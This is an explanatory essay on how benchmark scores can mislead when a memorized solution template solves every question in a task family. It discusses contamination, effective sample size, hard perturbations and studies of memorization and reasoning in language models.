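# Measuring reasoning when one memorized template can solve the whole task family

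## Task families, solution templates and what a score can show

"How many basketballs fit in a school bus?" is a Fermi problem, a question that people can answer only by estimating, usually after breaking it into quantities that are easier to guess. Researchers collect such questions into benchmarks, which are tests with fixed scoring rules, and give them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers often treat the share of right answers as a measure of how well a model reasons.

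That reading becomes doubtful when one method answers every question on the test. The standard solution to the bus question is to divide the volume of the bus by the volume of the ball. The same division works for tennis balls in a shipping container or marbles in a bathtub, and *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) used it to generate part of SYNTHFP, a dataset of Fermi-style questions. A task family is a set of questions like these, which come from one pattern and differ only in names, numbers or other details. Each question is an instance of the family. A solution template is the fixed sequence of steps that answers every instance once somebody fills in the details.

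*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a mathematics benchmark with 40 question generators, expresses the idea in symbols. A pattern τ has a set Θ of permitted settings, and its family is the set of questions x(τ, θ), one for each setting θ in Θ. In the bus family, a setting is a pair of objects, X and Y. A list of 500 objects gives 500 × 499, or 249,500, ordered pairs, each of which makes a question. Half of these questions are about how many of the larger object fit in the smaller. A short program can print them all without adding a new idea to the test.

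### What the template does and what it leaves

Suppose the cabin of the bus holds 40 cubic metres and a basketball takes up 7 litres. The template gives 40 ÷ 0.007, or about 5,700 balls. It specifies which quantities matter and how to combine them, and working that out is a large part of the problem for someone new to this kind of question.

The template doesn't supply the two volumes, and errors in them carry into the answer. Kalyan and colleagues give an example from T5, an early language model that they trained on Fermi problems. To find how many jelly beans fill a bucket, the model correctly divided the bucket's volume by the bean's. But it used 0.005 cubic feet for the bucket, where the reference solution has 0.67, and its volume for the bean was about four times too large. It therefore gave an answer of 10, when the reference answer is about 5,600.

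The template also includes no check that dividing the volumes is appropriate. Balls poured in at random fill a little under two thirds of the space, which lowers the estimate from 5,700 to about 3,600, and the seats lower it further. Omitting the check hardly matters for a rough estimate like this, but it matters a good deal for "How many 15-metre flagpoles fit in a school bus?" Dividing the volumes gives a few hundred, but the right answer is zero because the poles are longer than the bus.

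### Answers, templates and ways of finding methods

A model that answers the bus question correctly may have stored that one answer, or it may have stored the template, which answers the whole family. It may instead have a general way of finding methods, which would have led it to the division even if it had never seen it used. The stored answer doesn't help with a question about tennis balls. The template does, but it fails on flagpoles. A general way of finding methods should work on flagpoles too, and on problems that don't involve fitting things into other things. Real models presumably have a mixture, with stored answers to famous questions and templates for common ones.

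A template is hard to classify because it is more than recall of an answer and less than a general skill. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) describes something close to it. The paper uses the term "shallow generalization" for cases where training on copies of some of a benchmark's questions also raises scores on its other questions, which the model has not seen, but not on related benchmarks. It suggests reporting a control benchmark from the same field beside the main one, since a gain on the main benchmark alone points to shallow generalization.

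Which of these things a model has learned depends partly on its training data. Item contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in that data. Task contamination is the presence of many other questions of the same kind. The distinction goes back to Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, who call item contamination "test data contamination". They were concerned with claims that models could do a task after seeing few or no examples of it. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, offer a thought experiment in which one model has seen 3 school mathematics problems of a certain style and another has seen 10,000. The first may still need several steps of real searching to solve its next problem, while the second can come closer to repeating a practiced routine. The numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows where between them the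 change would come.

Item contamination is the easier of the two to guard against, at least in principle. Developers can search the training data for the test questions and delete any they find, or examiners can write new questions after training has ended, but neither step removes the template. The line between the two kinds of contamination is also blurred. Spiesberger and colleagues define a semantic duplicate as a training example that has the same logical structure as a test question but different wording, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. When they ran standard filters on confirmed semantic duplicates of programming problems, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. In a templated family, nearly every instance is a semantic duplicate of every other, so finding no item contamination gives little reassurance.

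### Why the score does not settle the matter

A small formula shows what the score leaves open. Let m be the chance that the model knows the template for a question, e its accuracy when it applies the template, and g its success rate without the template, when it has to find a method by itself. Then

score = m·e + (1 − m)·g

The examiner has one score from which to infer three unknowns. Someone interested in reasoning mostly wants g, which equals (score − m·e) ÷ (1 − m). Suppose the score is 95% and m is 0.95. If the model applies templates perfectly, e is 1 and g is 0. If e is 0.95, g is also 0.95. An examiner who is unsure by five points how accurately the model carries out a known method therefore can't tell whether g is 0 or 0.95.

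With m at 0.2, the same five points move g only from about 0.94 to 0.95, so the score is a good guide to what the model can do unaided. As m approaches 1, the score carries almost no information about g. At 0.99, a model that always finds methods scores only one point higher than a model that can find none. It is hard for outsiders to determine m because, as Li and Flanigan point out, the makers of closed models do not release their training data.

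The formula is a simplification, because a model can know a template but fail to recognise that a question calls for it, or know it only well enough to use it on easy numbers. A high e still has some value. On the bus question, e includes the estimates of the two volumes, so a high score is some evidence that the model can estimate or remember sizes, even if it learned the division by rote. But the score doesn't support the claim that the model chose the division. Nwadike and colleagues make the more general point that quite different processes can produce the same final answers, and they conclude that examiners should inspect the intermediate steps as well.

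### How many questions a test really contains

Adding instances to a task family does little to solve this problem. A model will probably get each new instance right if it has the template and wrong if it doesn't, so results within a family are correlated and carry less information than the same number of independent results.

Effective sample size puts a figure on the loss. It is the number of independent questions that would carry as much information as a set of related ones. Suppose each result has variance σ² and any two results from the same family correlate at ρ. The average of n such results has variance σ²·[1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n, while the average of k independent results has variance σ² ÷ k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives

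effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With ρ at 0 this is n, and with ρ at 1 it is 1 for any n. In between, it cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies the same limit to repeated attempts at one problem, and finds that 256 attempts are worth about two independent observations.

When ρ = 0.9, a model gets nearly all of a family's instances right or nearly all of them wrong. A thousand instances of one family then count as 1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent questions. Spreading the questions over more families raises the count greatly. Fifty instances of one family also count as about 1.1, so 100 families of 50 instances, 5,000 questions in total, count as about 111, a hundred times as many as the single family.

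| Correlation within a family | 1,000 instances of one family | 100 families of 50 instances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 111 |
| 0.74 | 1.4 | 134 |
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 377 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Qiu (2026) measured the value 0.74 in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, for a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school word problems into templates and refills them with new names and numbers. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the score varied from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With 10 problems from each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Going from 5 problems per template to 10 would narrow the spread by only about 2%.

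*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, about 0.9, for a test with about 45 questions on each of 118 maintenance rules for industrial equipment. The paper concludes that its more than 5,000 questions provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones. That estimate looks too low. By the paper's own figures, a typical model's accuracy varies from rule to rule with a standard deviation of 0.22. For right-or-wrong answers at 75% accuracy, a correlation of 0.9 would require a standard deviation of about 0.41, and the model would have to get the questions on almost every rule either all right or all wrong. A standard deviation of 0.22 implies a correlation nearer 0.25 and an effective sample size somewhere above 400, which is still less than a tenth of the actual number of questions.

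Ignoring the correlation between related questions makes error bars too narrow. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing them by cluster, and on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard errors were three times as large as the naive ones. Independence also matters in safety tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, assumes roughly independent trials when calculating what a clean result proves.

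The formula measures information about some wider ability, of which the families are a sample. Someone who only wants to know how well a model does on "How many X fit in Y?" learns a lot from a thousand instances. Also, ρ does not show why results within a family are correlated. Qiu found a correlation of 0.40 among problems that shared only a subject and a difficulty level, so a family's results can be correlated because its problems are all easy.

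Effective sample size and the score formula also describe separate problems. Testing many families makes a score precise, but it doesn't show how the model got its answers. If a model knows the templates for half the families on a test, and gets 98% right on those and 2% on the rest, the correlation within families is about 0.92 and the error bar is wide. If the model then learns the remaining templates and gets 98% on every family, the correlation drops to zero and the error bar narrows, but the score becomes useless as a guide to g.

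### Changing the question

To tell the explanations apart, examiners need questions whose results depend on which one is right. The mildest change is a surface variant, which the original solution template still solves, such as the bus question with tennis balls. A model that has only stored the answer should fail it, while a model with the template and a model that can find methods for itself should both pass. Surface variants can therefore expose memorized answers but cannot distinguish the other two kinds of model. Changing the numbers in a problem usually produces only a surface variant. Sun and colleagues criticize earlier mathematics benchmarks for this, and they chose settings for their own generators that change the path to the solution.

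A hard perturbation is a small change after which the original template gives a wrong answer. Swapping basketballs for flagpoles is one, and it changes no more words than swapping them for tennis balls, so the amount of editing is a poor guide to the kind of variant. De Silva and colleagues build theirs by inverting the conditions that trigger a maintenance rule, so the previously correct repair is now wrong. To answer correctly, a model has to detect that the familiar method no longer works. In the formula, e falls to zero for a model that keeps applying the template. Its errors can also reveal that it is doing so, since an answer of several hundred flagpoles fairly clearly comes from the template.

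Developers create a held-out family by keeping its pattern, not just its instances, out of training. If they succeed, m is zero and the score equals g. Outsiders can rarely confirm this for a large commercial model, but researchers who do the training themselves can choose some families to train on and others to test. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, explains why this choice is difficult. If the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure, an improvement may come from reusing a template. If they have nothing in common with the test, a failure to improve shows only that there was nothing to transfer. The benchmark therefore spreads individual rules across the training tasks and recombines them in the test, so that an agent has seen the rules but not the full procedure.

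## The view that high scores on familiar tasks show recall

Many researchers argue that a model that has seen thousands of questions like those on a test is probably repeating what it learned from them, so its score shows recall unless somebody demonstrates otherwise. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, attribute much of the success of language models to "memorized answer-reasoning patterns rather than genuine inference".

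Nwadike and colleagues make a more careful case. They accept that models can reason, but argue from definitions that a right answer to a familiar kind of question is poor evidence of reasoning.

### A definition that leaves templates out

Nwadike and colleagues use "memorization" to mean reproducing text from the training data almost word for word. Memorization in this sense fails once the wording changes more than slightly. One of their examples asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and nobody could work out that name from the question.

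They use "comprehension" in a rather unusual sense, to mean relying on learned associations that still hold when a question is reworded. For example, if a question asks where Sammy might go to be among people and one option is "populated areas", a model can pick that option just by associating "people" with "populated areas".

They define reasoning as search. The solver starts from a question x and moves through intermediate states, s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, until a state meets the stopping condition H(x, s) = 1. It chooses each step based on the current state and can't determine in advance how many steps it will need. Under this definition, carrying out several steps in a fixed order does not count as reasoning.

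A solution template is a fixed sequence of this kind, so a model that runs one isn't reasoning by this definition, however accurate it is. The definition also explains how a model that has seen 10,000 problems of one style differs from a model that has seen 3, because the first no longer has to search. In their scheme, task contamination turns a test of reasoning into a test of comprehension, and item contamination turns it into a test of memorization.

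They support the definition with a result from complexity theory. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, does a limited number of sequential operations for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. A fixed sequence of operations can fit within that limit, but a search whose length depends on the problem generally can't. To do such a search, the model has to write down intermediate results and continue from them.

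Oddly, on this view, the same question can test reasoning in one model and comprehension in another. Nwadike and colleagues list a GSM-Symbolic problem about remoras attached to a dolphin as an example of reasoning, but by their own argument, enough practice makes this kind of school problem routine. They also advise benchmark makers to release programs that generate new instances of a task family, but a memorized template would solve the new instances just as well.

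### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Nwadike and colleagues call for inspecting intermediate steps, and they rank evidence accordingly. An accuracy figure alone ranks lowest, publishing the model's steps without checking them ranks only a little higher, and checking each step ranks highest.

They propose two measures for this. The step validity rate is the average share of correct steps in a solution, and the verified solution rate is the share of solutions in which every step is correct. The two can differ a lot. If solutions have ten steps and each step has an independent 95% chance of being correct, the step validity rate is 95% but the verified solution rate is about 60%.

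The obvious objection is that a model may write plausible steps that had nothing to do with how it reached the answer. Nwadike and colleagues concede that this happens, but reply that examiners can measure it by altering a step that ought to matter and checking whether the final answer changes accordingly. They add that developers can train models to depend more on the steps they write.

These checks would catch a model that recites an answer and invents a justification, but they are much less effective at detecting a template. A model that divides 40 cubic metres by 0.007 to get 5,700 basketballs has written only valid steps. If the examiner changes the 40 to 80, the answer doubles, so the steps are faithful too. Both would be true whether the model worked out that it should divide or had seen the same division many times. Nwadike and colleagues also suggest measuring accuracy under different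 limits on the number of steps. This might work better, because a model that searches should need more steps on harder questions, while a model using a template needs about the same number every time.

Wu and colleagues tested whether models rely more on stored answers or on stored templates. They gave models 158 altered problems from RoR-Bench with varying amounts of help. Average accuracy was 84.75% when the prompt contained the correct answer, 57.85% when it contained a worked solution with the answer masked, and 28.17% with no help. They conclude that the models' memory is anchored mainly to answers. But a model that copies an answer from its prompt isn't recalling anything from training, and the masked solutions roughly doubled accuracy, so the models also used the steps. An experiment that shows recall would need some control over what the model saw in training.

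### Knights and knaves

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) included that control. It used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. Suppose Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave, while Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is one. The only consistent answer is that Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave.

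Their program builds a random logical statement for each of N people. It then tries all 2ᴺ ways of assigning the roles and keeps the puzzle if exactly one is consistent. To alter a puzzle, it replaces all or part of one person's statement and looks for a version with exactly one solution that differs from the original's. For example, if Oliver instead says that he and Jacob are both knights, then both are. The program can also keep the logic and change the names, the order of the statements or the labels, so that knights and knaves become saints and sinners. All of these are surface variants, because the same method still works. The solver assumes a role for one person, looks for a contradiction, and goes back if there is one.

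Xie and colleagues then defined a memorization score:

memorization score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after they are altered. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and still solves 40 of those 90 after they are altered, its consistency ratio is 40/90 and its score is 0.9 × (1 − 40/90), or 0.5. This means the model solved half of all the puzzles only in their original form.

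A model can get a positive score without memorizing anything. Suppose it reasons through every puzzle but makes random slips, so that it solves any puzzle, original or altered, with probability p. Its score is then p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. A score well above that needs another explanation, and memorized answers are the natural one.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini (trained them further) on the puzzles, using 1,000 examples for most puzzle sizes. GPT-4o-mini came close to 100% accuracy on its training puzzles, and memorization scores on the eight-person training puzzles reached about 0.5. Changes to the logic generally reduced accuracy more than new names or a new order did. The exception was a version in which knights lie and knaves tell the truth, where accuracy fell almost to zero. That change is closer to a hard perturbation, because a method that assumes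 knights are truthful gives wrong answers. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models associate knights with honesty, so the failure may come partly from ordinary English usage as well as from the training puzzles.

The same training also made the models better at puzzles they had not seen. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally helped with puzzles that had other numbers. After GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, with answers but no worked solutions, its accuracy on new eight-person puzzles rose from near zero to 52%. A random guess would be right once in 256 tries. There are around 10²⁴ possible puzzles of that size, so the model can't have stored the answers in advance. Llama3-8B improved even when every training answer had at least one role wrong, though GPT-4o-mini did not.

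During training, the memorization score rose, even though the models failed a smaller share of the puzzles they had solved once those puzzles were altered. Both can happen because the score is this share multiplied by accuracy. For example, if accuracy rises from 30% to 100% and the share falls from 80% to 50%, the score rises from 0.24 to 0.5.

A model can memorize its training puzzles and get better at new ones in the same training run, which counts against treating memorization as a sign that a model can't reason. The results count less against the claim that models learn templates, because one method solves every puzzle in the study. A model that improves on eight-person puzzles after practicing on five-person ones may have learned all or part of that method. Xie and colleagues leave open whether their models learned shortcuts that solve only some of the puzzles.

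They also tried to predict which training puzzles a model would still solve after the puzzles were altered. For three-person puzzles, a classifier using Llama3-8B's internal activity scored 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is too weak to support much of a conclusion about any single answer.

### An internal direction for reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported a much clearer internal signal. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer of the network updates. Hong and colleagues recorded these numbers in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, at the last token of each question, just before the answer begins. They averaged them over a set of questions that need reasoning, such as school mathematics, and over a set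 that needs memory, such as trivia. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

r = (mean of h over reasoning questions) − (mean of h over memory questions)

Here h is the list of numbers at a given layer. The result, r, is a direction in the space of possible lists, which Hong and colleagues call a linear reasoning feature, or LiReF. It separated the two kinds of question in all four models, in English and in Chinese.

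To see whether the direction affects answers, they replaced h with h + αr during inference. With a positive α, Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K's school math problems rose from 49.0% to 53.1%, and Gemma2-9B's accuracy on the reasoning questions of MMLU-Pro, a college-level exam, rose from 29.2% to 44.7%. These were among the better results, and the gain was under 1.5 points in six of the twelve comparisons on reasoning tests. A negative α usually helped on memory questions.

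The most direct evidence about recall comes from suppressing the direction during reasoning tests. This lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, the source of its templates, and very mild suppression slightly improved accuracy on GSM8K. Hong and colleagues infer that the models had probably seen GSM8K in training and were answering it partly from memory. That may be right, but any disturbance, even one unrelated to reasoning, would also lower accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic if the models were already less reliable there.

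A larger problem is that the labels describe the questions, not how the model answers them. Hong and colleagues counted every GSM8K problem as reasoning, including any that a model had seen with its answer. For MMLU-Pro, they told GPT-4o to score each question by adding 0.5 if it contained numerical values and 0.3 for each calculation, and they counted questions scoring above 0.5 as reasoning. The direction may therefore separate mathematical questions from factual ones. Isolating recall would require testing the model on the same questions both when it has trained on them and when it has not.

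Later work gives reason to take this worry seriously. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, repeated the comparison on one very small model with 400 questions matched for length. A single direction separated mathematics problems from trivia with 99.75% accuracy, but a classifier given only which words each question contained reached 96%. Nabi also found that the direction changed considerably after reinforcement learning. The average cosine similarity between the old and new directions was about 0.45, where 1 would mean no change.

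Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, ran into a similar difficulty with deduction, induction and abduction. They took each kind of reasoning from a different benchmark, and a classifier could tell the three apart perfectly from a model's internal activity. When they removed the information about which benchmark a question came from, accuracy fell to chance. This was inevitable because benchmark and kind of reasoning matched exactly, so the experiment exposes a confound but doesn't rule out a real signal. In a more useful control, pushing the model along the supposed reasoning directions did not do significantly better than pushing it in random ones. Hong and colleagues' main results lack this control because they compare each model only with and without the push.

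Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, asked whether such directions drive what a model writes. In two small models, they removed internal features that contributed to a concept's direction but not to the next token. This usually lowered the concept score but mostly left the token unchanged. For the concept of reasoning, removing features that contributed only to the token changed it in 92% of cases and barely changed the score. These results partly follow from how they chose the features. For toxicity and truthfulness, removing features that contributed to both the direction and the token often changed the token. Still, the study shows that a concept can be easy to detect in a model's internal activity without determining its next word.

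Hong and colleagues' experiments show that a simple intervention can shift performance on these tests, but they don't provide a way to detect whether a model recalled a particular answer.

### Why a right answer is not evidence of recall

Recall clearly explains some successes. The fine-tuned models in the knights-and-knaves study solved many puzzles only in the exact form they were trained on, too many for random errors to explain. But this does not show that every correct answer to a familiar problem comes from recall.

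Suppose an examiner thinks a model is equally likely to recall the answer to a familiar question or work it out. Suppose also that the model is right 98% of the time when it recalls the answer and 95% of the time when it works it out. After a right answer, the probability of recall is 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.95), or about 51%, so the right answer is almost no evidence of recall. Now suppose the model would fail a surface variant of the question 90% of the time if it had recalled the answer and 5% of the time if it had worked it out. If it does fail the variant, the probability of recall rises to about 95%.

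The examiner may have good reason to start with a higher probability of recall, for instance because the question is all over the internet. But then the evidence for recall is what the examiner knows about the training data, and the right answer adds nothing to it. The same objection applies to people who cite high scores as proof of reasoning.

A model that has stored an answer can give it without deriving it, so even clear proof of recall doesn't show whether the model could also have derived the answer. Most adults, for example, know by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 but could also work it out.

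### What the view predicts

The recall view can be tested once its proponents specify what a model has stored. The table shows what should happen to the score when examiners replace familiar questions with new ones that are otherwise equally hard.

| What the model relies on | Surface variants | Hard perturbations | Held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Large fall, often with the old answer repeated | Large fall, often with the old answer repeated | Close to guessing |
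| Stored templates | Little or no fall | Large fall, with wrong answers that match the template | Close to guessing |
| A general way of finding methods | Little or no fall | Small fall | Little or no fall |

The new questions need to be as hard as the originals, because larger numbers or longer statements can lower a score for reasons unrelated to memory. One safeguard is to make the same changes to questions from an unfamiliar family. If recall is responsible for the high scores on the familiar family, scores should fall further there.

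If high scores on familiar tasks show recall, further training on a task family should raise a model's score on surface variants but not on hard perturbations, where a stronger habit of applying the template might even lower it. If training improves both scores, the model is learning more than the template.

Held-out task families are the strongest test of the view, because neither stored answers nor stored templates would help with them. A high score on a new family would be hard to attribute to recall, provided that the family needed a new method. The transfer that Xie and colleagues found isn't evidence of this kind, because all their test puzzles, whatever the number of people, belong to the family they trained the models on.

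## The view that a learned method counts as reasoning

People also solve familiar problems with methods they have learned. An engineer who divides one volume by another is using a method she learned at school, and few would deny that she is reasoning. Some researchers apply the same standard to language models. They think much of reasoning is recognising which method fits a problem and applying it to new material, and that it doesn't matter if the method came from training.

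Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue on philosophical grounds that a model reasons when it imitates people thinking aloud, tests the steps it produces and revises them, even if it lacks the understanding that philosophers have usually required. They concede that this kind of reasoning is brittle, because models have little common sense or experience of the world to check it against. Dividing volumes to find how many flagpoles fit in a bus would be an example, because it ignores whether a flagpole is too long to fit.

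### Learned methods in people

Psychologists call a stored method a schema, which is very nearly a solution template. *How Content Affects the Categorization and Problem Solving of Algebra Word Problems* (Blessing, 1992) describes a schema as a set of slots. Someone who recognises a problem about a boat on a river recalls the equation for distance, speed and time, fills in the known values and solves for the unknown one.

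Recognising which schema to use is often the harder part. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems, without pencil and paper, by how they would solve them. The undergraduates, who had just finished a course in mechanics, mostly grouped problems by appearance, such as "blocks on inclined planes". The doctoral students grouped them by the law of physics that solved them, such as conservation of energy, and took about 45 seconds per problem, compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

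In a second set of 20 problems, Chi and colleagues varied the objects and the laws separately. Two problems were identical except for the final question, which changed the law the solver needed. One novice sorted the whole set by appearances, while a professor's groups matched the intended laws for all but one problem. These are single cases, but they suggest that expertise includes the ability to recognize which method a problem needs despite its wording, an ability that a hard perturbation also tests.

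Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that experts mostly judged problems by their underlying structure but did worse when surface features were similar. Blessing likewise found that people solved algebra problems faster and more accurately when the story was typical of the method. Since surface details affect people's reasoning too, a drop in a model's score when an irrelevant detail is added doesn't by itself show that the model isn't reasoning.

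However, Blessing distinguishes schemas from "weak methods", such as breaking a problem into smaller goals, which are slow but work in any field. People can fall back on weak methods when no schema fits. A model that had only schemas could not, so it would share only part of human reasoning.

Learned methods seem to be a large part of what models need. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) extracted 32 million short procedures from recorded solutions and let three models look up relevant ones while working. Average accuracy on mathematics, science and coding tests was 19.5% higher than without the lookup, and 8.9% higher than in a control that used the same number of attempts.

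Knowing when to use a method matters too. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) presents evidence that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and receives rewards for right answers, mostly teaches the model when to use mechanisms it already had.

### A test with trillions of templates

A model that appears to have learned a method may only have stored many solutions. To rule this out, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024, *Physics of Language Models*) trained small models from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems, so they knew everything in the training data.

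Their generator, iGSM, picks some objects, such as schools, classrooms and backpacks, and sets which can contain which. It then makes each quantity depend on up to four others or on a random number. Finally, it writes one sentence for each dependency, shuffles the sentences and adds a question about one quantity. To keep the arithmetic easy, it replaces every result with its remainder after division by 23.

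In one easy problem, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks and each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks. The number of film studios at Central High is the sum of these two numbers, 30, which is 7 modulo 23. Another sentence implies that each film studio has 22 backpacks in total, so Central High has 7 × 22 = 154 backpacks, which is 16 modulo 23. The solution takes seven operations and doesn't use two of the problem's six sentences.

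To count solution templates, Ye and colleagues replaced every number in a solution with zero, relabelled the variables in order of appearance and reduced each name to its type. Two solutions share a template if the results are identical. They then estimated the number of templates using the birthday paradox, which is that repeats appear surprisingly early in random draws. For instance, with 7 billion equally common templates, the first repeat should come after roughly 100,000 problems, so a sample of that size with hardly any repeats implies billions of templates.

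They calculated that there are at least 7 billion templates for problems with 15 operations and 90 trillion for a harder set with 21. Their standard model had about 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model learns. To store the templates for the harder set, it would have to fit 900,000 into each parameter, which is impossible.

Ye and colleagues also split the templates, using about three quarters for training and the rest for testing. This is arguably better evidence than the count, because even a model with unlimited memory would have no stored template for a test problem.

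The researchers then tested the models on problems longer than any in training. After training on problems with up to 21 operations, the standard model solved 99.5% of new problems with exactly 21, 96.0% of those with 28 and 84.3% of those with 32. If each step had stayed as reliable as it was at 21 operations, accuracy at 32 would have been about 99%. The model had therefore learned something that extends to longer problems, though less well than a correct computer program would.

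The network's depth also mattered. On the 32-operation problems, a model with 4 layers scored 27%, while one with 20 layers and about half as many parameters scored 87%. Earlier work had found that how much knowledge a model can store depends on its total size, not its depth. The deeper model's advantage therefore suggests that it was computing the answers rather than looking them up.

### What the probes found

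The models almost never calculated a quantity that the answer didn't require, even though they wrote their solutions from start to finish without a draft. To find out how, Ye and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal activity. They froze the trained model, apart from a small adjustment to its input layer, and trained each probe to predict a fact such as whether a quantity was needed or whether the model could calculate it next. As a control, they repeated the procedure on a network with random weights, where the probes did much worse.

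Before the model wrote its first step, the probes could identify which quantities it would need, with 99.6% accuracy on 21-operation problems and 95.5% on 32-operation ones. They could also identify which quantities depended on which others before the model had processed the question. The training solutions never required a complete map of these dependencies, so the model had learned more than it needed to reproduce those solutions.

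A model may not use information that a probe can detect, but here the probes' errors matched the models' errors, which is some evidence of use. When a model calculated an unnecessary quantity, the probe had marked that quantity as necessary in 51% to 83% of cases, depending on the test set. Ye and colleagues did not test for use more directly by altering the models' internal activity to see whether the solution changed.

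### Where the counting argument fails

The count rules out storing every solution whole, but a model could store the pieces. Suppose each step of a 14-step solution can take one of ten forms. That gives 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, possible solutions but only ten forms to learn, so a large number of templates doesn't mean there is a lot to learn. The model still has to choose the right form at each step, and the probes suggest that it does so by planning.

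One general procedure also solves every iGSM problem: find the quantities the question depends on, put them in order and calculate them. The models practised only this procedure, which is about as complete a case of task contamination as one could construct. Their success shows that practice can produce a flexible procedure, not just a collection of fixed ones.

The argument applies only when the solutions differ in many ways, so it doesn't apply to "How many X fit in Y?" All 249,500 instances in that family share one template, which a very small model could store. Ye and colleagues also don't claim that their results apply directly to large models such as GPT-4.

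### Same or different

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) also presents a mathematical theory of how a network can learn a template and apply it to unfamiliar material. It defines a template as a string that mixes ordinary symbols with wildcards. Replacing each wildcard with a symbol produces an instance. Different wildcards must receive different symbols, none of which may already appear in the template. For example, ααβST matches QQRST but not QQQST, where α and β would both be Q.

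Each template z has a correct label f*(z). The simplest interesting task has two templates, αα with the label +1 and αβ with the label −1, so the network has to determine whether two symbols are the same. It might train on AA, BB, AB and BA and then be tested on CC and CD, where memorized facts about A and B don't help.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer can learn any task of this type. If x is a test string that matches the template z, and f̂(x) is the network's output, then with high probability

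|f̂(x) − f*(z)| ≤ C√(log(1/δ) ÷ n) + C√(1 ÷ ρ)

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is a small allowance for bad luck, and C is a constant that depends on the task and the network's settings. The diversity ρ is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one symbol fills a wildcard in an example of a template. With 1,000 equally common symbols, a given symbol appears in 2 of every 1,000 αβ examples, so ρ is 500. Halving the second term would require 4,000 symbols.

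The guarantee therefore requires many examples, many different symbols, and a finite set of templates. The templates must never overlap, because a string that matched two of them could have two correct labels. The proof covers a very wide network in which only the final layer is trained. The network has one layer of attention, the operation transformers use to compare the parts of their input.

The network succeeds because attention gives it a table of which positions hold the same symbol, and that table is the same for CC as for AA. A fully connected network, an older design, has no such table, so for it CC has nothing in common with either AA or AB. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that no amount of training data solves this problem.

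Surprisingly, the theory also implies that very wide transformers fail when the answer must itself be a new symbol, as in the task of repeating whatever symbol appears. Adding one adjustable number to each attention unit corrects this.

The theorem explains how a model could pass surface variants, including ones with names it has never seen, but it doesn't cover the choice of a method. Suppose the template is "How many α fit in a β?" and the label is "divide the volumes". The flagpole question matches this template, so a network that generalizes perfectly in the theorem's sense will divide the volumes and get the wrong answer. The theorem also doesn't cover the estimate, because it requires every instance of a template to have the same label, and the number of balls depends on the ball and the container.

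### Combining known methods

A more demanding test is whether a model can combine familiar methods in a way it hasn't practised. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training small models to manipulate data structures such as lists and search trees. Some models practised single operations, such as inserting an item into a list. Others practised sequences of operations in which each step used the result of the previous one.

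Practising single operations improved performance on those operations but helped little or not at all when a task mixed insertions and deletions, while practising sequences improved both. The gap was widest on a task that splits into branches and later merges their results. Every model performed that task's single operations almost perfectly, but the scores of models that had practised only single operations fell to nearly zero on longer versions of the full task.

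Accumulated errors probably don't explain the whole collapse, since getting each step right 99% of the time would still mean completing a 30-step task about 74% of the time. He and colleagues add that earlier steps can produce intermediate results unlike anything in single-operation practice.

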